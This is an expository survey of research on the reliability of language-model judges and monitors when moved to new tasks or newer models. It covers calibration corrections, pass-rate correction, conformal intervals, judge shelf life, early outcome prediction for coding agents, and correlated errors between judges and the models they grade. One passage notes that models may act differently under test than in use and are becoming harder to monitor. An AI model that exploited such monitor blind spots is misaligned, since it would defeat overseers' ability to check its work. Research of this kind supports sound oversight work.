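Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a judge's probabilities, learned on one task, still helps on another. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions in each of eight tasks: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, summarisation, coding, questions that invite false answers, and two sets of yes/no questions. For each answer, the judge stated the probability that it was correct. They checked the answers mostly by fixed rules, such as whether code passed its unit tests.

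A transfer moves one judge from one task to another. Eight judges, each moved from each of eight tasks to the other seven, gave 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 primary transfers. Four larger judges added 224, and a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, added 56. Having the first eight judges grade answers from a different small model, Llama-3.2-1B, added another 448, for a total of 1,176.

The main correction they tested was Platt scaling, which applies the intercept-and-slope correction from clinical risk scores to a judge's stated probability. Temperature scaling changes only the slope, so a stated probability of 50% stays at 50%. For each transfer, they fitted one version of each correction to 24 labelled answers from the source task and another to 16 from the target task. They tested every version on the remaining 24 target answers. The table gives the average Brier score in the 448 primary transfers and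 the share of transfers in which correcting the judge's probabilities made the score worse.

| Correction | Labels used | Average Brier score | Made worse | Made worse, second answer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source task | 0.362 | 34% | 24% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target task | 0.278 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source task | 0.267 | 13% | 8% |
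| Temperature scaling | 24 from each of the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% | 9% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target task | 0.243 | 9% | 5% |

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, replacing source labels with target labels helped most with Platt scaling, the more flexible method. It reduced the share of transfers in which scaling did harm from 34% to 12%. With temperature scaling, the share fell only from 13% to 9%, which is well within the uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between Platt scaling with source labels (34%) and temperature scaling with target labels (9%), but that comparison changes both the method and the labels.

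Platt scaling's intercept probably explains why. Suppose a judge's scores are nearly useless on the source task, where 20% of the answers are correct. Platt scaling would set the slope close to zero and give every answer a probability of about 20%. On a task where 70% of answers are correct, the resulting Brier score would be 0.46. Temperature scaling would move every probability towards 50%, for a Brier score of about 0.25. The slope was in fact almost zero in a fifth of the Platt corrections fitted to source labels.

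A judge that states 50% for every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25. The uncorrected judges did much worse, and the best correction in the table did only slightly better. The judges were also poor at ranking answers, with an average AUROC of 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making bad judges less confident.

The larger judges are more informative. The four with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 without correction. Platt scaling with source labels raised it to 0.317 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.232 to 0.284 with source labels and fell to 0.180 with target labels, which did no harm in any of its 56 transfers. A correction fitted to another task can hurt a better judge more, but a few labels from the right task made the larger judges'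 probabilities much more useful than a constant 50%.

Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. In one test, a user accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and set the rest aside. Platt scaling fitted to the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, which cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from the decisions by 44%. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can neither cause this problem nor correct a misplaced threshold.

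These results have limits. Twelve of the 13 judges are small by current standards, and both models that wrote the answers are even smaller. Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so whether a correction counts as harmful depends partly on chance. The 1,176 transfers also reuse the same few hundred questions, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent transfers would. Afrin and Shihab widened their intervals to allow for this. Labels were weak for some tasks, and a small language model decided 65% of the labels for the summaries. The share of replies that contained no usable number also varied from 2% to 11% depending on how the prompt was worded.

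### What an accuracy gap can reveal

Before moving a judge, a company might compare how many of the answers are correct in each setting. If 60% are correct in the source setting and 62% in the target setting, the two may look similar enough for the judge's probabilities to carry over. Afrin and Shihab call this difference the accuracy gap. (It concerns the accuracy of the answers, not of the judge.)

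In their data, the gap correlated only weakly with the harm done by Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from the second model. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers was the predictor that worked for both answer models.

A short example proves that the gap cannot settle the question. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a score of 1/4 and the other half a score of 3/4. In the source setting the scores are accurate, so a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second are correct, and half of all the answers are correct. Now consider two target settings in which the judge again gives each score half of the time:

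- In the first, the scores mean what they meant before, and the calibration error is 0.
- In the second, they are reversed. Three-quarters of the answers with a score of 1/4 are correct, and a quarter of those with a score of 3/4. Every score is wrong by 1/2, so the calibration error is 1/2.

Half of the answers are correct in both target settings, so the accuracy gap is zero in both. The scores also have the same distribution. Together, the accuracy gap and the score distribution therefore can't distinguish a perfect transfer from a disastrous one.

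Their other argument concerns methods that use no target labels. Suppose the judge cannot tell the target answers apart and gives them all the same score. In one world a quarter of the answers are correct, and in another three-quarters are. A method that uses only unlabelled answers gets identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same probability that an answer is correct. The true values are 1/2 apart, so that probability will be wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the worlds. Without target labels, only an assumption that rules out one of the worlds can remove this limit, not more data or a cleverer method.

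The accuracy gap can still prove that a transfer has failed. If a judge states an average probability of 80% and only 60% of the answers are correct, its probabilities must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average. Afrin and Shihab built a formal test on this fact. It starts with the accuracy gap and subtracts any part that a change in the judge's average score could explain, any error the judge already had at the source, and a margin for sampling error. The remainder is a lower bound on the calibration error in the target setting.

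The test is weak because its margin is large. With 16 labels from each setting, the margin is about 2.7, and since an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, the test could not have rejected anything. With 1,024 labels from each setting, the margin is still about 0.33. In simulations based on the judges' real records, the test detected only 13% of the transfers with a calibration error above 0.1. It never overstated an error, so a rejection is trustworthy, but a pass is almost no evidence that the error is small. Afrin and Shihab conclude that someone with 16 target labels should use them to correct the judge rather than to test it.

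### Importance weighting

Covariate shift is an assumption that rules out the troublesome worlds, because it says that an answer of a given kind is as likely to be correct as before. Under that assumption, importance weighting can make labelled source data stand in for the target setting. Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which is how much more common that kind of case is in the target setting. Suppose that 80% of the source questions are maths and 20% are history, and that the target setting has the opposite mix. Each maths question then gets a weight of 0.25 and each history question a weight of 4. If the judge's Brier score is 0.1 on maths and 0.3 on history, its unweighted source average is 0.14. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.26, which is exactly its Brier score on the target mix. Fitting Platt scaling to the weighted cases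 would likewise give the best correction for the target mix.

The result is exact if covariate shift holds, the weights are correct, and every kind of case in the target setting also occurs in the source setting. The last condition is called overlap. If the source data contained no history questions, for example, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

In practice the weights are unknown, so researchers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the classifier estimates that a source case is three times as likely to have come from the target setting as from the source setting, that case gets a weight of 3, after an adjustment for the sizes of the two samples. Afrin and Shihab trained such a classifier on the words in the questions. In the typical transfer it told the two tasks apart perfectly, because tasks such as maths problems and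 questions about a passage of text share so little vocabulary. No source question looked like a target question, so all of the source questions got nearly the same weight, and the average Brier score was 0.362 with or without the weighting.

A failure like this could also come from a bug, a poor classifier or too little data. To check, the researchers constructed a shift that met all three of the method's conditions. Weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 with plain Platt scaling to 0.256, as good as using the true weights, so the method worked when the tasks overlapped. The researchers note that the real tasks failed to overlap when described by the words they contain, and that another description might have shown more in common.

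They also tried a standard correction for label shift, which adjusts the probabilities to account for a change in the share of correct answers. The correction made results worse in 49% of transfers, so these changes of task were not simple label shifts either.

A common check on the weights, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², can look good despite the problem. It falls when a few cases have most of the weight, so the typical value of 23.9 out of 24 in Afrin and Shihab's transfers means only that the weights were nearly equal. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had the same difficulty in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they reweighted the logged responses of one model to estimate the quality of others. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was above 80%, but the method picked the better of two models only 47% of the time. The first model had rarely written the kind of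 response typical of the others.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a small labelled sample from each new setting instead. They learned how a judge's scores related to reference labels on one model's responses, then checked whether predictions based on that relation were right on average for other models. The relation held for three ordinary variants but failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it misjudged by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the study shows agreement with a stronger judge. The check also covers only the average, so it would pass the judge with reversed scores in the example above, whose errors cancel out. This is good enough for estimating a model's overall quality, but not for using each score to decide what to do with an answer.

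### Correcting a pass rate

When only the overall figure matters, a judge can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, provided that its error rates are known. For a judge that passes or fails answers, sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The pass rate is then

pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy).

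Solving for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a pass rate of 60% gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, which is the true accuracy.

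Now suppose that the judge moves to a new task, where the model is again right half of the time but the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 0.75 without anyone noticing. The judge will pass 52.5% of the answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.525 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 37.5%. That estimate is 12.5 percentage points too low, while the raw pass rate was only 2.5 points too high.

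The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is unbiased under label shift, where the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the test data but the judge's error rates do not. The paper describes the correction more broadly, as unbiased under distribution shift. The paper's simulations tested label shift, and the correction stayed accurate while several rival methods did not.

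Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates do change. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers. Fiedler used each judge's grades to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen. In the table, each cell after the first row gives the estimate based on Mistral Large's grades, then the one based on Gemma 4's, in percentage points.

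| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 / −3.8 | −12.7 / −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 / −5.7 | −33.0 / −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 / −0.8 | −0.2 / −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 / −0.8 | +14.9 / +13.7 |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw pass rates put it well behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it much further behind. The 95% intervals for the corrected estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong answer. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed that false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

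The instability comes from the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. The formula divides any error in the pass rate by J. When Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma 3's answers, J was 0.64 in maths and 0.18 in biology, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would become 1.6 points in maths and 5.5 in biology. The drop in J also shows that a judge's error rates can fail to carry over from one subject to another, even within a single benchmark.

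Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and whether it differs between them, before trusting any correction. These checks clearly flagged a problem in biology. They flagged none in maths, because the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the corrected estimates still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically level.

PPI++, the method in the last row, was the most dependable. It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample and adjusts that share using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge adds little error. But the method needs labelled answers from each model, and in biology its estimate of Gemma's lead was about three times too large.

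*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked a classifier on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, then corrected its results over 65,704 pairs on the stated assumption that its error rates were the same throughout. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the defects in a commercial AI agent's conversations. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. This kind of correction cannot help there, because a reported rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity.

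*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a milder example. An automatic scorer put the difference between two conditions at 11.3 percentage points, and a more careful rater put it at 7.0. The correction lowered the scorer's figure to 3.2, which was almost as far from the rater's as before, and the interval around it included zero.

It may also be simpler to skip the judge and count how many of the labelled answers from the target setting are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares this count with the corrected estimate from a judge, given the same number of human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. By its formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise. None of the seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two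 answers, was accurate enough, but a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Conformal intervals that allow for a shift

Conformal methods report a range of plausible values instead of correcting a single number. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied them to judges' ratings. In the simplest version, researchers measure how far the judge's score was from the true score on each of a set of labelled answers. If 90% of those errors were below 0.2, then a new answer with a score of 0.6 gets an interval from 0.4 to 0.8, apart from a small adjustment for sample size. As with conformal sets, the 90% guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the labelled ones.

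Importance weights can extend the guarantee to a new setting. When researchers choose the width of the interval, they give more weight to errors on answers that are common in that setting. The method still needs the two settings to overlap, but it fails more safely than weighted Platt scaling. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain that if a new question is unlike all of the labelled ones, the formula gives most of the weight to the possibility of an unlimited error. The method then returns a set containing every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative. They reduced the problem by comparing questions by meaning instead of exact wording, and by limiting the weight that an unfamiliar question can have. On multiple-choice questions from a range of subjects, their sets contained the right answer more reliably than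 standard ones, especially when the subjects were very different.

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) develops a version for judges that divides the questions into a few groups, estimates from unlabelled data how common each group is in the source and target settings, and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. For each answer, it returns a set containing "correct", "incorrect" or both. Across 336 transfers between seven tasks, the sets contained the true label 88.2% of the time with the standard method and 96.2% with the new one, against a target of 90%. The number of transfers below the target fell from 128 to 48.

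To achieve this reliability, the method returned sets containing an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels. It gave a definite verdict on only about 13% of the answers and returned both labels for nearly all the rest. The judge's scores contributed very little compared with a method that ignored the answers and returned both labels 96.2% of the time and neither label otherwise, which would be just as reliable with an average of 1.92 labels.

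Shihab and Afrin prove that this is close to unavoidable without an assumption about the new setting. A method with a 90% reliability guarantee that holds for any target labels must meet it even if every answer is correct or every answer is incorrect. Nothing available to the method distinguishes these two cases, so "correct" and "incorrect" must each appear in at least 90% of its sets, and the average set must contain at least 1.8 labels. Making the sets much smaller requires either an assumption that links the two settings or labels from the new one.

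*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, offers the most promising assumption of this kind. Its method, RoWCI, reduces each case to a simple description, called a state, of features that explain when the judge goes wrong. It then matches source and target cases by state rather than by their full text. Maths and history answers have few words in common, but a judge might describe both as confident in tone with a gap in the reasoning, and its errors on such answers might be similar in both subjects. In tests that changed the judge or model, the way responses were produced, or the topic, RoWCI's intervals contained the true score at closer to the intended rate than the intervals from the other methods tested.

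Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adapted the method to train language models, and set out its steps:

1. Fit a simple model that predicts the true score from the state, using labelled source cases.
2. Measure that model's errors on a separate set of labelled cases.
3. Train a classifier to tell source states from target states, and turn its output into importance weights.
4. Use the weighted errors to set the width of the interval around each new prediction.

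A model's responses change as it learns, so they repeated the third and fourth steps throughout training with fresh unlabelled responses. The resulting models had higher average accuracy than those from any comparable method they tested, with a lead over the runner-up of about 5% on familiar kinds of problem and 7% on unfamiliar ones. This is indirect evidence that the intervals carried useful information after the shift, because the new training method could also have contributed to the improvement.

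Lee and colleagues give two conditions for the intervals to be valid. Every state that occurs in the target setting must also occur in the source setting, and a given state must imply about the same chance of each true score in both. Using fewer, broader states makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because a broad state can group together answers that the judge handles well on one task and badly on another. Unlabelled answers are enough to check the first condition, but checking the second requires labelled answers from the new task.

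## Judges asked to assess newer models than they were tested on

A language-model judge reads a question and the answer given by the model it oversees. When a company replaces that model with a newer one, the judge is in a new setting even if users keep asking the same questions.

Suppose a judge gives high scores to clearly argued answers. An older model produces clear arguments mainly when its answer is correct, so 80% of its answers that score 0.8 are correct. A newer model produces clear arguments even when its answer is wrong, and only 65% of its answers with that score are correct. Whether a given answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so this is only a covariate shift with respect to the full text. It is a conditional shift with respect to the score alone, because the chance that an answer scoring 0.8 is correct has changed.

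A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so a monitor's test results may not apply to later behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how fine-tuned judges perform when the questions stay the same but the answers come from better models. They took questions with known answers from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Nine models answered the questions. The four weak models, mostly older, got 17% to 26% of the maths problems right, and the five strong ones got 42% to 50%.

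Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

The researchers made judges from three base models using three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate correct verdicts, in this case ones that GPT-4o had written with explanations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer a correct verdict to an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two. For each combination they trained one judge on weak models' answers and another on strong models' answers to the same questions. They then compared the judges on three measures:

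- Future-proofing is the weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak answers.
- The gain from retraining is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers minus the weak-trained judge's accuracy on the same answers.
- Backward compatibility is the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers minus the weak-trained judge's accuracy on the same answers.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, on maths problems that the judges had not seen in training.

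| Base model and recipe | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
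| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Every weak-trained judge did worse on strong answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and by 3.6 on average. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained judges from only two of the base models, the drops were 0.1 to 1.8 points. With about 2,500 pairs in each test, chance could produce a difference of nearly three points, but all 15 differences were drops.

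These falls do not prove that the judges' training had gone out of date, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Before that training, the three base models also did worse on the strong models' maths answers, by an average of 3.5 points.

The gain from retraining is better evidence, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same answers. It was positive in all 15 cases. In maths it ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged 4.1, and on MMLU-Pro it ranged from 1.3 to 4.4. The 7.6-point gain is for Mistral-24B with DPO in the paper's text, but for Ministral-8B with both methods in its accuracy table. SFT alone gave the smallest gains. Retraining also did little harm on old answers. Backward compatibility in maths ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a company could usually replace the old judge with the new one.

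How the researchers trained a judge mattered more than how recent its examples were. The Llama judge trained on weak answers with both methods scored 55.3% on strong answers, while the one trained on strong answers with SFT alone scored 42.2%. The nine judges trained on weak answers ranked almost the same on weak and strong answers, with two pairs of neighbours swapping places and one pair tying. A company could have used the old test to choose among these judges, but the test would have overstated the chosen judge's accuracy on strong answers.

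The judges saw mostly questions of middling difficulty for each model. Singh and colleagues dropped a question for any model that answered it correctly in all 20 attempts or in none, because they needed a correct and an incorrect answer to show the judge. For Llama-3.3-70B, this left 47% of the maths problems and 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Half the answers were correct by design, so the tests could not show the effect of a newer model being right more often.

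### New questions and further training

New questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than new models did. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy on fresh answers to its training questions with its accuracy on answers to new questions. In maths, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 4.9 points. The largest fall was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for the strong-trained Mistral-24B judge with both methods. The untrained base models did almost equally well on the two sets, so the new questions were no harder. The judges had probably learned something about the training questions, such as their answers.

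The two effects add up. The weak-trained Mistral-24B judge with both methods scored 76.9% on weak answers to familiar questions, 71.4% on weak answers to new questions, and 65.2% on strong answers to new questions. Its developer could have honestly reported the first figure, which would be almost 12 points too high for a user with new questions and a newer model.

Training a judge from scratch each time takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also took the weak-trained DPO judges and trained them a little further on strong answers. They concluded that this let the judges adapt in a more balanced way than training on weak or strong answers alone. Their accuracy table supports a more modest conclusion. On strong answers, further training raised the Llama judge's accuracy from 33.9% to 37.2%, about half the gain from full retraining. It raised Mistral-24B's accuracy by only 0.7 points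 and did not change Ministral-8B's.

Future-proofing nevertheless improved for all three judges, and came within a point of zero for Mistral-24B and Ministral-8B. This was mainly because those two judges' accuracy on weak answers fell, by 1.7 and 1.1 points respectively. A judge can therefore look more future-proof without getting better at assessing new models, so the measure is of little use without the underlying accuracies.

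The judge can also be replaced with a newer model, but the new judge needs its own test record. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had different judges assess the same answers. Moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one benchmark. Across four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, no upgrade brought a statistically significant improvement on any of the three datasets in which a judge chooses between two answers, and no judge was best on all three.

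### A labelled check for each new model

Each maths judge in the shelf-life experiments trained on 70,000 pairs. Finding out whether an existing judge still works on a new model takes far fewer labels. Landesberg and Narayan propose what they call a transport test:

1. Label a sample of the old model's answers, and use it to fit a function *f* that turns the judge's score *S* into an estimate of the true score *Y*. The function can also take account of an answer's length, since judges often favour long answers.
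2. Label 50 to 200 of the new model's answers, and calculate *Y* − *f*(*S*) for each.
3. Check whether the average of these differences is compatible with zero.

The average difference is exactly the error in the judge's estimate of the new model's quality, because

E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)].

If it is compatible with zero, the evaluator can keep using *f*. If not, the evaluator should refit *f* with labels from the new model or make no claim about the new model's level of quality, such as an average of 0.75. The evaluator may still be able to say which of two models is better.

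Suppose the calibrated judge estimates a new model's average quality at 0.75. The evaluator labels 100 answers and finds that the true scores average 0.05 less than the judge's estimates. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the 95% interval for the average difference is about −0.09 to −0.01. The judge fails because the interval excludes zero. With 50 labels and the same average difference, the interval would be about −0.11 to +0.01, and the judge would pass. A judge can therefore pass on a small sample despite a considerable error. An evaluator who needs to know the average quality to within 0.03 should check that the whole interval lies within 0.03 of zero.

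Landesberg and Narayan fitted their calibration to the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. The three ordinary variants that passed were a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Only one was a different model, and it came from the same developer, so these passes are weak evidence about newer models. The deliberately unhelpful model failed, but the judge correctly ranked it last.

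A judge whose scores were calibrated on a weak model's answers will tend to understate a newer, better model. This is an inference from a separate experiment in which the researchers varied the share of positive labels in the calibration data while keeping it at about 51% in the test data. When only 30% of the calibration labels were positive, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates, stayed almost unbiased, as theory predicts for label shift. But when the shares matched, its typical error was more than three times that of the calibrated scores.

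The basic test checks only the average, so the researchers suggest a stricter version that sorts the answers into ten groups by score and checks each group. This version would need many more labels.

### An outcome predictor applied to new coding agents

An overseer can also judge an agent before it finishes a task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will complete a task, so that evaluators can stop the run early. On three benchmarks, the system cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% and changed their measured success rates by one to two percentage points on average.

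*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines whether averages like this hide larger errors for particular agents. Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The predictor has two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, and stops a run when either is at least 95% confident. Cao trained it on nine agents and applied it to the tenth, leaving out each agent in turn.

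The predictor reached a decision on 2,822 runs. It predicted success in 2,465 of them, with an average confidence of 96.6%, and was right 94.6% of the time, so on average its confidence in success carried over well to agents it had never seen. It predicted failure in the other 357, with an average confidence of 96.1%, but was right only 85.4% of the time. Nearly half of these wrong predictions of failure were about one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, which had succeeded in all of its test runs.

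The error for GPT-5 mini was much larger than the average for predictions of success. The predictor was about 97% confident in its 235 predictions of success for this agent, but only 78% of them were correct. GPT-5 mini succeeded less often than the agents in the training data (a label shift), but correcting for this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy only from 0.19 to 0.14. Cao then retrained the predictor on different groups of eight agents. In all nine retrainings that left out GPT-5 mini, the predictor was still overconfident in these predictions, with a median gap of 0.14. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similarly persistent gap of 0.11, although each retraining produced only about 32 to 40 of them.

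The nine retrainings all used the same recorded runs for testing, so they are not independent confirmations, but they make it unlikely that the gap came from an unlucky choice of training agents. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 97.5% did not help either, as the gap for GPT-5 mini grew from 0.11 to 0.17.

Errors of this kind were not widespread. When the same predictor scored two new agents, the typical difference between their gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 threshold Cao had set in advance for a general problem. The predictor's confidence would probably have been about right for a different agent, but an evaluator testing GPT-5 mini would have stopped many runs and counted them as successes when they were going to fail.

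Cao repeated the audit on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, with 29 models and a predictor trained on that benchmark's runs. For the 27 models with enough predictions of failure, the median gap was 0.01 in either direction. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, so the audit could not check whether that error recurred. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.26, which neither confirms nor rules out a repeat of the earlier error.

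### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge's accuracy can also depend on how closely it resembles the model it oversees. In the extreme case, a model grades itself. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own computer programs, it failed Landesberg and Narayan's test, with calibrated scores that were 0.065 too high on average. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than other judges ranked them. Because the judges were ranking the same answers, the difference is less likely to reflect better work. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

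Other researchers doubt that judges favour answers because they wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A fair test compares how often the judge does this with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

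Shared mistakes could explain part of the disagreement. A judge that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give that dose in its own answers and accept it from any model, whether or not it recognises its own writing. Earlier studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models in general. Their measure of similarity builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

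k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree in this way on 91%, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also uses the models' stated probabilities and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

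Researchers had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. They note that this does not prove similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

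Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that models from the same developer also made more similar errors.

More recent judges follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they shared mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of much weaker open-weight judges was only 0.07.

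A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to an overseer. Suppose that a model and its judge would each get 10% of questions wrong, and that the judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. If *p* is the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If a judge and a model are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the judge accepts a tenth of the model's wrong answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.07, it accepts about 16% of them, and at a correlation of 0.56, about 60%. The judge's own accuracy is the same in all three cases, so its error rate as an overseer depends on both models. Testing the judge on one model's answers can therefore reveal little about how well it would assess another model whose mistakes are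 more like the judge's.

Adding judges whose errors are correlated helps less than adding independent ones. By a standard approximation, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For the three frontier judges, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found that taking the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Using a different type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

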